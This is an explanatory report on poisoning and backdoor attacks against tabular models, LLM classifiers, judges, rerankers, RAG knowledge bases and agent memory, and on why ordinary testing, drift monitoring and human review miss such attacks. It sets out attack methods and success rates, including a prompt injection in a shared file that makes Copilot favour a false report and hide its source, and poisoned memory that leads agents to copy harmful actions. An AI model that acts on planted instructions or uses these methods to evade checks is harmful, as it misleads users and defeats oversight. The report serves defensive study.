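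The main trigger set some fields to ten standard deviations above their average, so a range check would easily find it. The researchers also trained XGBoost for comparison, and it never responded to the trigger. They trained it on clean data, so this result doesn't show that XGBoost is safer.

Nassiri and colleagues tested an attacker who could only choose which genuine rows went into the context. Filling up to 20% of the context with correctly labelled rows that closely resembled the opposite category had no systematic effect on accuracy, but other ways of choosing rows might do more harm.

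#### Changing one decision without a trigger

An attacker who targets a single decision does not need a trigger. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, copied the row that the model was about to classify, gave the copy the wrong label and put it in the model's context. The table shows how often this reversed a correct prediction, averaged over 30 datasets.

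| Wrongly labelled copies | TabICL | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 65% |
| 2 | 79% | 90% |
| 3 | 94% | 97% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

The contexts had between 432 and 2,400 rows. Copies with the correct label reversed almost no predictions, so the effect came from the false label. Performance on other rows hardly changed. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested broader poisoning of the context, where false labels on the most central rows did lower overall performance, but only by about three or four percentage points.

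TabPFN's calculation shows how one row can have so much influence. The model gives each example row $j$ a weight $a_j$, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of the wrong answer is the total weight of the rows that carry the wrong label:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sum_{j\,:\,y_j = \text{wrong}} a_j$$

When a single copy reversed the prediction, it received an average weight of 31%, which was not enough to decide the outcome alone. But its presence also raised the combined weight of genuine rows in the wrong category from about 11% to 45%, so together they outweighed the correct answer.

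Ordinary trained models can have the same weakness. When Alparslan trained other models on the same poisoned rows, one copy reversed 98.7% of the correct predictions made by a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It reversed 52% for CatBoost, another form of boosted trees, and only 1.8% for logistic regression, a simpler method that was also less accurate to begin with.

The main difference is that the poisoned row needs to be in the table only when the model makes its decision. If a bank's model reads its examples from a live table, an employee who records loan outcomes could apply for a loan, add a copy of the application marked as repaid, and delete it after the decision. Nothing would remain in the table to explain the approval. Alparslan recommends restricting who can write to the table, logging the rows behind each prediction, and checking for copies of the new row before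 every decision. The last check found every poisoned row in the experiments, but it would miss a row that was similar rather than identical. It raised false alarms for about 2% of rows when there was no attack.

### What a small group of underpriced policies costs

Some poisoning attacks raise a model's error on all its predictions. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues studied such attacks on simple pricing and assessment models in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), using data on health care, loans and property. An attack that affects predictions for only a small group of customers is much harder to detect from the overall error.

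Suppose an insurer has 100,000 policies and sets each premium at the predicted claim plus 25%. For 200 customers who share a city and an occupation, the expected claim is €4,000, so the premium should be €5,000. A backdoor halves the predicted claim to €2,000, as in the health insurance experiment, and the premium falls to €2,500. The insurer then loses €1,500 on each of these policies instead of earning €1,000. These figures are invented and leave out the insurer's other costs.

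If the model's errors in the group averaged zero before the attack, lowering its predictions by an amount $b$ adds $b^2$ to the group's mean squared error. When the group makes up a share $s$ of all policies, the overall increase is

$$\Delta \text{MSE} = s\,b^2 = 0.002 \times 2{,}000^2 = 8{,}000$$

If the typical error (again the root mean squared error) was €2,200 before the attack, it rises to just €2,202. The next table shows what happens if the group is larger and the total number of policies stays the same.

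| Policies in the group | Typical error over all policies | Yearly result at the right price | Yearly result at the poisoned price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | €2,202 | €200,000 profit | €300,000 loss |
| 1,000 | €2,209 | €1 million profit | €1.5 million loss |
| 5,000 | €2,245 | €5 million profit | €7.5 million loss |

The group may well grow, because low prices attract customers and a dishonest broker can send more of them. In the last row, the typical error has still risen by only 2%, which could easily be mistaken for a normal year-to-year change.

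The loss would be obvious to anyone who looked at the group separately. After a year, its claims would come to about 160% of its premiums, compared with 80% at the right price. Chance could not explain this, because if individual claims vary by about €2,200 around their expected value, the average over 200 customers varies by only about €160, far less than the €2,000 gap between predicted and actual claims. But it is hard to know which of the many possible combinations of city, occupation and other fields to examine.

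Retraining is also more likely to help here than in fraud detection. The group's real claims enter the next training set and raise the prediction again, unless the attacker keeps adding false records. When a fraud model misses a fraudulent claim and the insurer pays it and records it as honest, the new training data doesn't correct the error.

### When the trigger is a real customer profile

The customers in the pricing example fill in their forms truthfully, so the attack resembles a subpopulation attack (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2020) more than a backdoor. In a subpopulation attack, the attacker makes the model fail on a natural group of similar cases without changing those cases when the model processes them. The researchers tested this on census records as well as images and text. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places such attacks between attacks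 on a few known cases and attacks that damage all predictions, because the attacker chooses a kind of case without needing to know exactly who will belong to it.

In a table, a backdoor and triggerless poisoning of a group can produce the same model. Suppose the trigger function $T$ sets a customer's city and occupation to the attacker's chosen values. If a genuine customer already has those values, then $T(x) = x$, and the record counts as both clean and triggered. The model can't give both the right answer and the attacker's answer for that record unless the two are the same. A backdoor in a table therefore fits the formal definition exactly only if no genuine customer has the combination, which is why Pleiter and colleagues made sure that none of their clean records did. The more customers who have it, the more the attack resembles triggerless poisoning.

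Whether outsiders can join the group depends on how well the company verifies the fields. Anyone can claim to exercise regularly, so anyone who knows about a trigger based on exercise can use it. A trigger based on age and address mostly benefits people who really have that age and address, and an attacker would need to recruit them.

Whether any real customers have the combination also affects how a company can find the problem. If some do, the company can compare their predicted and actual results, as in the pricing example. If none do, the company has nothing to compare until the attacker uses the backdoor. Having real customers in the group doesn't always help, however. Jagielski, Severi and their co-authors proved that, under certain assumptions, no defence can protect models that judge each case mainly by its closest neighbours in the data. If most of the records about a small group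 are false, the training data may not contain enough evidence to show which are genuine.

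## Wrong outputs from language models that classify, rank or advise

Companies also use language models to make decisions about text. A model can route a customer's message to a team or decide whether to approve a payment request. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) describes human resources departments using language models to assess and rank job applicants. Developers also use them to grade other models' work. An attacker can corrupt these decisions by poisoning the training data, as with models that score tables, or by putting a false document where the model will read it.

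### Why a fixed list of answers does not remove a backdoor

A developer can restrict a model to a short list of answers, such as "billing", "technical support" and "delivery". The model then can't print a confidential document or write its own tool call, but a backdoor can still make it choose a wrong answer from the list. Software that checks the format will accept a "yes" that approves a fraudulent payment, because it looks the same as a "yes" that approves an honest one.

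Some applications act on confident answers and pass uncertain ones to a person or a stronger model. A backdoor can get past this check because the poisoned examples train the model to give the attacker's answer a high probability.

### The NanoJev experiment

*Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) reported a backdoor in a model of this kind. Jev is a commercial model from TypeSafe that makes decisions for other software. An application sends it a situation, a question and the allowed answers, and Jev returns probabilities instead of text. It can choose among up to 255 options, estimate the probability that the answer is yes, or give a rating on a scale. The paper cites a test in which Jev judged preferences and facts almost as accurately as GPT-6 for 0.36% of the cost.

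Outsiders can send questions to Jev but can't train it, and TypeSafe has not published its training examples or its reward formula. The researchers therefore studied backdoors in NanoJev, a separate small model that they could train, built on an open imitation of Jev, rather than in the official service. They also showed that adding text to a customer's message could change the official service's decisions without any poisoned training data. Their two most effective methods produced the attacker's answer at least 97% of the time on three tasks.

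#### Keeping the backdoor to one task

The clean training set had 1,000 invented examples. In 375 of them, the model had to route a support ticket; in 250, decide whether a customer wanted to cancel a subscription; and in 375, rate how serious a problem was. The attacker wanted the model to send any ticket with the trigger to the billing team.

The researchers made the poisoned examples by taking tickets that belonged to other teams, adding the trigger and changing the label to "billing". They used 50 or 100 of these, for poison rates of 5% and 10% relative to the clean examples.

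They also added the trigger to 125 cancellation and severity examples but kept the correct labels. The trigger is unrelated to the answer in those examples, so training on them should teach the model to respond to it only when the question is about routing. The attacker therefore needs 175 or 225 altered examples in total, more than the poison rate suggests. When the trigger appeared in cancellation and severity questions, the backdoored models were still right 91.6% to 94.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the model before this training. The researchers did not test a version without the 125 examples, so it is unclear how much these helped.

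#### Poisoned labels and poisoned rewards

The team planted the backdoor in two ways. In supervised training, the model learns to give a high probability to the labelled answer, which is "billing" for a poisoned ticket. A penalty limits how much training changes the model.

In reinforcement learning, the model draws an answer $a$ for the input $x$ and receives the reward

$$r = c - p(a \mid x)$$

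where $c$ is 1 if the answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and $p(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gave to the answer. The formula is meant to produce honest probabilities, since a confident mistake costs more than a hesitant one.

Suppose the model reads a poisoned ticket about a technical fault and assigns a 90% probability to "technical support" and 5% to "billing". If it draws "technical support", the false label makes this a confident mistake, and the reward is −0.90. If it draws "billing", the reward is 0.95. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The attacker changes only the labels that determine which answers count as correct, and the reward formula stays the same.

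The table shows the results for two triggers, a rare word and a well-known name, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Poison rate | Success with the rare word | Success with the name | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the unadapted model) | None | 2.0% | 2.0% | 84.0% |
| Supervised | 5% | 76.1% | 89.0% | 92.3% to 92.6% |
| Supervised | 10% | 92.9% | 100% | 90.4% to 90.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5% | 82.8% | 98.2% | 92.5% to 94.0% |
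| Reinforcement learning | 10% | 96.4% | 100% | 91.7% to 93.2% |

Clean accuracy rose because the same training included 1,000 correct examples of the three tasks, which the unadapted model had never practised. A model trained on the clean examples alone would be a fairer comparison, and it might have scored higher than all of these models. But a company that compares a specialised model from the internet with a general one would see only the improvement, and might choose the backdoored model because of it.

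The name worked better than the rare word at both poison rates. Like other names used as triggers, it could also appear by accident in a customer's message.

These figures come from an easy setting. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test examples, so the success rates may be lower on messages from real customers, and only 75 of the test examples were routing tickets. The attacker also trained the whole model and published it for others to download. This is plausible, since the open model that NanoJev is built on had more than 900 downloads in a month, but the experiment doesn't cover a supplier who contributes only part of the data.

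### Backdoored judges and rankers

A judge is a language model that scores the answers of other models. A company might use one to choose between suppliers or to check the quality of its own chatbot. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter judge that scores answers from 1 to 5. They also trained a second model, which the attacker enters against other models, to include the backdoor's trigger in every answer.

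The researchers altered 10% of the judge's training examples and compared attackers with different amounts of control. The table shows the results on 80 test questions with a rare word as the trigger.

| What the attacker controls | Average score before | Average score after | Answers given the top score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text of some examples, but not their scores | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.3% |
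| The text and scores of randomly chosen examples | 1.4 | 3.0 | 25.0% |
| The text, the scores and the choice of examples | 1.5 | 4.9 | 93.8% |

The choice of examples matters because some answers in the training data deserve the top score anyway. Adding the trigger to one of those teaches the judge little, because the answer's quality already explains the score. An attacker who can choose will add the trigger to poor answers and raise their scores, so that only the trigger explains them. With this much control, altering 1% of the examples was enough to get the top score 81.2% of the time.

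The backdoored judge gave the attacker's answers an average score of 4.9, while GPT-4o-mini, which had no backdoor, gave them an average of 1.6. A company that also used a judge from another supplier would therefore notice a large disagreement.

The judge's ordinary accuracy would be less helpful. Tong and colleagues measured it as exact agreement with GPT-4o-mini, which was 42.5% before the attack and 45.0% after it. Across all their settings, agreement fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points, but individual results varied too much for a drop of this size to mean much. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that good benchmark results cannot guarantee a judge's integrity.

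Some judges pick the better of two answers instead of giving scores. When the attacker had full control of the poisoned examples, the attacker's model beat a competing model 95.0% of the time, up from 22.5%. Its win rate did not rise when the poisoned examples were chosen at random. An annotator who can alter only the examples they happen to receive may therefore have much less influence than the highest figures suggest.

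The same method worked on a reranker, a model that puts search results in order of relevance. The researchers poisoned 10% of its 200,000 training passages. In 6,980 test searches, it ranked the document containing the trigger first 96.9% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the attack. They also backdoored a guardrail model, which let 82.9% of harmful requests through when the trigger was present. It had already missed 45.0% of them, so the backdoor added about 38 percentage points.

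*Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) describes an attack that adds fake users to a recommendation model's training data, together with products whose text contains a trigger. An online seller could then promote a different product by putting the trigger in its description.

Job applicants can try to influence a ranking without a backdoor. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* examines CVs with invisible instructions or repeated keywords. A company can look for these by comparing the file's text with what a person sees on the page, but that comparison would not expose a backdoor triggered by an ordinary, visible phrase.

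### False documents in a knowledge base

An attacker may be able to make a company's RAG assistant give bad advice by adding a false document to its knowledge base, without poisoning the model. Suppose an insurer's employees may approve claims of up to €5,000 without a second signature. If someone adds a memo that lists the limit as €50,000, the assistant may repeat that figure when employees ask.

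Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, worked out in February 2024 what such a document has to do. The retriever must select it for the chosen question, and it must then lead the language model to the attacker's answer. The chance of success is therefore roughly

$$P(\text{wrong answer}) \approx P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The two requirements can conflict. A document that only repeats the question is easy to find but doesn't lead the model to give the false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each document in two parts, one that resembles the question and one that supports the false answer.

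PoisonedRAG added five false texts per question to a knowledge base of about 2.7 million texts. On a standard set of factual questions, the system using that knowledge base gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, although the attacker could not see the knowledge base or use the retriever or the language model.

#### One false document among ten

Five false texts can fill the whole context if the retriever returns only five results. The model then sees no evidence for the right answer. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested a harder case in May 2026, with one false document and a retriever that normally returned ten. He asked 921 questions for which the retriever could find the right answer in Wikipedia, and used GPT-5-mini in four different designs:

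- A plain system searches once and answers.
- An agent can search again and look for confirmation.
- A debate system gives each document to a separate copy of the model, and the copies then argue.
- A recursive system writes code to search and compare about 2,600 passages.

Korn tested both an ordinary passage containing a false statement and a crafted document based on *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). The crafted document resembles the question more closely and presents the right answer as outdated. The table shows how often each led to the attacker's answer.

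| Design | Ordinary false passage retrieved | Attacker's answer if retrieved | Attacker's answer overall | Attacker's answer with the crafted document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 61.5% | 52.1% | 32.8% | 83.0% |
| Agent | 61.5% | 17.1% | 11.4% | 45.9% |
| Debate | 61.5% | 53.2% | 34.2% | 51.9% |
| Recursive | 94.5% | 18.9% | 18.7% | 27.0% |

For the plain system, multiplying the first two figures gives 32.0%, close to the 32.8% Korn measured. The retriever returned the crafted document almost every time. But for three of the four designs, most of the crafted document's advantage over the ordinary passage came from its wording, so a better retriever would not solve the problem.

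Without false documents, the plain, agent and recursive designs were each about 92% accurate. On the questions that each had answered correctly, the crafted document succeeded 81.9% of the time against the plain design, 43.8% against the agent design and 24.4% against the recursive design. The debate system is harder to judge because it failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack, perhaps because of how Korn rebuilt it.

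The recursive system may have done best because it compared sources more carefully or because it read far more true passages. Korn's experiment can't show which. GPT-5-mini is also a small model, and more capable models may be harder to mislead.

Users rarely got a warning. With the crafted document, the plain system both answered correctly and pointed out the contradiction in at most 7.5% of cases, and the agent did so in at most 14.9%. The true figures are probably about half as high, because the model that graded the answers often counted warnings that weren't there.

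Other tests suggest that competing evidence weakens these attacks. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), attacks became less successful as the researchers added more relevant texts to the knowledge base. A company rule that appears in a single file would then be easier to falsify than one that many documents repeat. However, attackers can imitate agreement. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes a single document that claims several sources support the false answer and gives a reason to think the older answer no longer holds.

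Even a reranker that nobody has tampered with can affect the result. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) tested documents containing hidden instructions and found that a reranker tended to move them up the list. Passing only the top five results to the language model removed some of these documents, but not enough to cancel the reranker's effect.

#### Documents that wait for a trigger

Each document in PoisonedRAG targets one question. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, May 2024) presented a more general attack. Its document appears in the results for any user question that contains a chosen word, such as a brand name, and stays out otherwise.

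A retriever turns every text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for documents whose embeddings are similar to that of the question. Let $p$ be the false document, $q_j$ an ordinary question and $q_j \oplus s$ the same question with the trigger $s$ added. The attacker searches for wording that minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left[\text{sim}(p,\ q_j) - \text{sim}(p,\ q_j \oplus s)\right]$$

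where $\text{sim}$ is the similarity of the two embeddings. A low value means that the document is close to questions with the trigger and far from the same questions without it. The document also contains a command for the language model, for example to criticise the brand.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested this in a collection of more than 8 million passages. Four open models gave the negative opinion for 80% to 96% of the questions that named the target, and never gave it without the attack. The test used only 25 questions for each trigger, repeated three times. The attack also worked on Chat with RTX, an NVIDIA program that answers questions about files on a user's computer. A single document could make the program criticise a product or print the emails it had retrieved.

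*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, July 2024) applied a similar idea to agents' memory. Some agents store past tasks with their solutions and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for a new task. The attacker adds a few false examples to this memory and searches for a trigger that gives any request containing it an embedding close to those of the false examples and far from everything else in memory. A request with the trigger then retrieves the false examples, and the agent copies the harmful action in them.

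The researchers tested agents for driving, answering questions and managing health records. They added 20 false examples to a memory of 23,000, four to one of 10,000 and two to one of about 700. On average, the agents retrieved only false examples in 81.2% of tests, and the intended harm followed in 62.6%. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point. The attacker normally needs to know which embedding model the agent uses, although triggers designed for one model often worked on others.

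Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker can write to the memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark from November 2026, examines an attacker who alters only the result of one tool call and lets the agent do the rest. After each session, the agent updates its memory $M$ from the record $\tau$ of what happened, and before the next one it retrieves whatever seems relevant to the new request $x$:

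$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = \rho(M_t, x_{t+1})$$

Here $U$ is the update, $\rho$ is the search and $c$ is the text that enters the context. The false tool result is part of $\tau_t$, so it can enter the memory and affect later sessions, even if the tool returns only correct results from then on.

#### Office assistants

Employees can usually add documents to their company's shared drives. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, August 2024) showed how an employee could use this access to mislead Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that searches a company's files.

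In their example, a sales manager at an invented company reports that sales are rising. A saleswoman shares a second report containing the false claims that sales have fallen and that the company will close its operations in the region. When a director asks Copilot about sales, the false report meets the retrieval condition but doesn't displace the true one, so Copilot presents both versions with links to the files. The attack fails because the director can see that the versions disagree and look into it.

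The attack succeeded when the report also contained an instruction for Copilot to prefer that report to other documents. Copilot then gave only the false version. Further text stopped Copilot from naming its source, which made the answer harder to check. The saleswoman needed no access to the manager's report or the director's files.

This is prompt injection through a shared document. Korn's crafted document relies on persuasion rather than commands, so a filter that looks for commands would probably miss it. RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested the 2024 version of Copilot, so their results don't show how the current version behaves.

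### How a false document compares with a trained backdoor

Chaudhari and colleagues designed Phantom to imitate a backdoor without any training. The user can see the same effect, but because no model has learned a rule, the attacker's requirements and the company's options are different.

| | Trained backdoor | False document |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the model's weights | In the knowledge base or the agent's memory |
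| What the attacker needs | Influence over training data or a published model | A way to add or alter text that the system reads |
| What sets it off | The trigger | Any question that retrieves the document |
| Whether a person can read it | No | Yes, if they find it |
| What removes it | Retraining, sometimes, or a different model | Deleting the document and everything derived from it |

Poisoned example rows that mislead tabular models at run time are in the same category as false documents, because deleting either one ends the attack. But any company that installs a generator trained to leak retrieved text also installs its backdoor.

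Deleting a false document does not always end its influence at once. RoyChowdhury and colleagues found that a document could still influence Copilot's answers after it was deleted. An agent may also have saved a paraphrase of a false statement in its memory, and a search for the original text would miss it. If a company responds to bad advice by replacing the language model, the false document remains and may mislead the new model too.

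An attacker could also combine the two methods. A backdoored reranker like the one in *BadJudge* would move any document containing the trigger above the other search results, so the attacker would not have to tailor each document to a particular question. The document would still have to make the language model produce the wrong output. None of these studies tested the combination.

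## Why ordinary testing and monitoring miss a backdoor

Companies test a model before they release it and monitor it afterwards, mostly by checking averages or a sample of cases. A backdoor that rarely activates barely changes an average and seldom turns up in a sample. The table follows the insurer's fraud model from its first test to the outcome of a claim.

| Check | What the insurer looks at | Why it can miss the backdoor |
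|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Accuracy on records kept out of training | Few or no test claims contain the trigger |
| Comparison with the old model | Claims on which the two models disagree | Most disagreements have harmless causes |
| Explanation tools | The influence of each field on the score | The trigger's influence disappears in the average |
| Drift monitoring | Changes in claims and scores over time | Triggered claims are too few to shift either |
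| Human review | Claims that the model flagged | The model doesn't flag triggered claims |
| Audit sample | Random claims that the model cleared | Triggered claims look like ordinary mistakes |
| Eventual outcome | Fraud that comes to light later | A paid fraud looks like an honest claim |

### Checks before release

If a trigger occurs in 1 of every 10,000 claims and the insurer tests its model on 2,000, the chance that the test set contains no triggered claim is

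$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{2{,}000} \approx 0.82$$

or about 82%. Even if the model gets every triggered claim wrong, its overall accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points. Chance has a much larger effect, since the measured accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time typically varies by about 0.7 points from one set of 2,000 claims to another. Yet a million claims contain about 100 triggered ones.

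A bigger test set helps only a little. The insurer would need about 30,000 test claims for a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger, and that claim would be one of roughly 3,000 errors. Real test sets can be much smaller, such as the 1,391 test records Kühlem and colleagues had for their health insurance models.

If only the attacker uses the trigger, it won't appear in a test set of genuine claims, however large the set is. If the insurer instead draws its test set from the same poisoned collection as its training data, the test set will include some poisoned records. But those records carry the attacker's labels, so the backdoor's answers match those labels and count as correct.

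Many companies also run a new model alongside the old one and compare their outputs. If the two disagree on 3% of a million claims, at most 100 of those 30,000 disagreements involve the trigger. An employee who read 300 of them at random would expect to find at most one triggered claim. If the old model learned from the same poisoned records, the two models agree on the triggered claims, so the comparison doesn't reveal the backdoor. The comparison can even favour the poisoned model, as it could with the backdoored NanoJev.

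Explanation tools can also miss a backdoor when developers look only at averages. A common method, Shapley values, divides a prediction among the input fields according to how much each one raised or lowered it. Developers usually look at a chart of each field's average influence. In Kühlem and colleagues' clean model of health claims, smoking and age had the most influence and the customer's city had little. Suppose the city normally shifts a predicted claim by €50, and a backdoor makes it shift the prediction by €2,000 for 1 customer in 10,000. The city's average influence rises only from €50 to €50.20. The Shapley values for that customer would look odd, but a developer would see them only after picking out that customer.

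### Checks during use

Drift monitoring compares recent inputs or scores with earlier ones. If the insurer's model normally clears 80% of claims, a trigger in 1 of every 10,000 claims raises that share to at most 80.01%. A sudden burst of similar claims might stand out, but an attacker can spread them over several months. The earlier period is also the baseline, so the comparison shows no change if the attacker was already using the trigger then.

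If people review only the claims that the model flags, they miss the ones that a backdoor keeps it from flagging. In other systems, a person reviews every case with the model's score next to it. A backdoored model can be as accurate as a clean one on ordinary cases, so reviewers who have seen its score be right hundreds of times have good reason to trust it. Their review then adds little protection in the few cases where the trigger makes the score wrong.

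Random audits can reach triggered claims, but an investigator would probably mistake one for an ordinary miss. In Kühlem and colleagues' vehicle data, 6% of claims were fraudulent, and the boosted trees missed 4 of the 92 frauds in the test set. At those rates, a million claims contain about 60,000 frauds, of which the model misses about 2,600. Suppose an attacker adds 100 triggered frauds. If the insurer investigates a random 1% of the claims that the model cleared, it should find about 26 ordinary misses and one triggered claim, but it has a 37% chance of finding no triggered claims.

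The last check is the real outcome, which may come late or never.

| Decision | When the company learns whether it was right |
|---|---|
| Premium for a policy | After about a year of claims |
| Approved loan | When the customer repays or defaults, possibly years later |
| Refused loan | Usually never, because there is no loan to repay |
| Claim paid without investigation | Only if someone investigates it afterwards |
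| Answer that leaked a document | Only if someone reads the log or the text turns up elsewhere |

### How far the errors spread

An attack is easier to notice when it affects more decisions. Jagielski and colleagues measure an attack on a group by its target damage $t$, the rise in the error rate inside the group, and its collateral damage $c$, the rise outside it. If the group makes up a share $s$ of all cases, overall accuracy falls by

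$$s\,t + (1 - s)\,c$$

For a backdoor, the "group" is the set of triggered inputs, so $s$ is tiny and $c$ is close to zero. For an attack on all inputs, $s$ is 1.

Jagielski and colleagues tested attacks on specific groups in a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. They took records from one group, gave them the wrong label and added them to the training data. When the poisoned records outnumbered the group's genuine ones two to one, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. The groups chosen by demographic traits had only 10 to 100 records each, so the figure for any one group is imprecise. The attack did more damage when an algorithm chose the groups by clustering similar people. In the five worst-hit clusters, about 45 poisoned records per cluster raised the error rate by an average of 37 percentage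 points.

Some groups are easier to attack than others, as *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) discusses. A company that tests a few groups and finds them unharmed therefore learns little about the rest.

Poisoning attacks meant to lower a model's accuracy on all inputs were long ineffective against neural networks. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a much stronger one, which calculates how a small change to each poisoned image would affect the finished model's accuracy. Altering 1,000 of 40,000 training images (2.5%) cut an image classifier's accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. The best earlier attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under the same conditions. The attacker knew the training data and method, but the poisoned images still cut accuracy by about 10 points when used to train a more standard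 version of the model.

The table applies these results to a million business decisions. It assumes that the group makes up 2% of customers and that the attack on it does no collateral damage.

| What the attack affects | Fall in accuracy there | Extra wrong decisions in a million | Fall in overall accuracy | Extra errors in a 2,000-case test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs, 1 in 10,000 | Up to 100 points | Up to 100 | 0.01 points | 0.2 on average |
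| One customer group | 14.7 points | 2,940 | 0.29 points | 6 |
| All inputs | 14 points | 140,000 | 14 points | 280 |

Real attacks on a group can be easier to see than the middle row suggests, because they can also reduce accuracy outside the group. In the census experiments, this collateral damage averaged 1.4 points for the five worst-hit groups, which would lower overall accuracy more than the errors inside a small group do.

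The more wrong decisions an attacker causes, the more visible the attack becomes. But an attacker who controls the trigger can save it for the most valuable cases. Paying a hundred fraudulent claims of €50,000 costs an insurer €5 million, as much as 5,000 mistakes of €1,000 each.

A 2,000-case test would include about 40 members of the affected group, and the model would make about nine errors on them instead of three. But the insurer doesn't know which group to check. Ten fields with five values each give 15,000 combinations of three values. If the insurer tested every combination and accepted a 1% chance of a false alarm on each, it would get about 150 false alarms. Jagielski and colleagues suggest a varied, carefully labelled validation set as a possible remedy, but the insurer would have to know which groups an attacker might choose.

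### When errors on all inputs go unnoticed

Cinà and colleagues point out that most attacks on overall accuracy would fail a buyer's acceptance test. That is true only if the buyer knows what accuracy to expect. A company training its first model might see 78% and conclude the task is hard. In the image experiment, even a one-layer network trained on clean data reached 83%, so a basic model and a small set of trusted records could have exposed the problem.

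A small error in the same direction on every case can also pass testing. Suppose poisoning lowers every prediction by €80 at the insurer with 100,000 policies, which charges the predicted claim plus 25%. The insurer loses €100 per policy, or €10 million a year, but the typical error rises only from €2,200 to about €2,201. The average error is a better guide because random errors cancel out, leaving the bias. But with 1,391 test records, the average varies by about €59 through chance alone, so a shift of €80 would not stand out. After a year of claims from all 100,000 customers, the average varies by only about €7 through chance, and the bias becomes obvious.

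The evidence takes longer to arrive with loans. A bank that approves 5,000 loans a month will have approved 120,000 by the time the first month's borrowers have had two years to default. If the economy has weakened in the meantime, the bank may blame it for the extra defaults.

### Who would notice

Poisoning happens where data enter the company, but the harm appears where the model is used, and often nobody is responsible for both. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about attacks on machine learning. Several data scientists did not know how others had collected or processed their data. One said the team just got the data from the client and trained on them. A manager at a bank had never worked on a project with the information security team. Several interviewees thought protecting the model was somebody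 else's job.

Only one of the 21 participants had tested a model for weaknesses to attack, and none monitored their models for attacks. They relied on the usual accuracy measures. One team occasionally compared its current data with the previous month's, and some waited for clients to report errors. Complaints can expose a backdoor that harms customers, but a fraudster has no reason to report that a false claim was approved. Mink and colleagues recruited their participants on a freelancing website and don't treat them as representative. Practice may have improved since 2023.

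People who know about machine learning may still not worry about its security. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that professionals with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. The survey covered only 12 people, so this is weak evidence.

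A company that buys a model often can't inspect the data behind it. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that 48.1% fine-tuned models made by others. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations, which tended to leave security to their suppliers. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

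In Grosse and colleagues' survey, only 6.6% of respondents said that outsiders had direct access to their training data, and 4.7% said that outsiders could reach both the training data and the model's inputs, which a typical backdoor attack requires. But 10% of those who kept their data closed took more than three quarters of it from public sources, where someone could alter it before the company collected it.

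Security managers report far more poisoning. In a survey of 3,001 of them in the United States and Britain, 26% said that data poisoning had hit their organisation, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* adds that 86% felt prepared for it. However, a company that sells compliance software commissioned the survey, and a manager's belief that poisoning occurred is not evidence of a backdoor. The managers' confidence is also hard to reconcile with Mink and colleagues' interviews. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found some cases of poisoning, but fewer attacks on machine learning than ordinary security incidents.

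Poor logs can prevent a company from explaining a wrong decision even after someone has noticed it. If the insurer stores only the claim number and the score, and the customer's address or occupation has since changed, nobody can reconstruct the combination that the model read. With a language model, an investigator would need the whole conversation, because a trigger may depend on its length, as well as the retrieved documents and the tool calls. To find the source of the poison, the company also needs what Cinà and colleagues call an audit trail, a separate record of who added or changed each piece of training data.

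### Backdoors that no test can find

Better testing would help with many of these problems, but there are backdoors that no practical test can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for an attacker who trains the model. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The model passes the bank's tests on held-out applications. The firm then secretly sells applicants instructions for changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

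The model $\tilde{h}$ answers 1 for approval or −1 for refusal. The firm keeps a secret key $k$ and a procedure that turns any application $x$ into a very similar one, $x'$, with the opposite result:

$$x' = \text{Activate}(x, k), \qquad \tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell $\tilde{h}$ from an honestly trained model. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the bank can examine.

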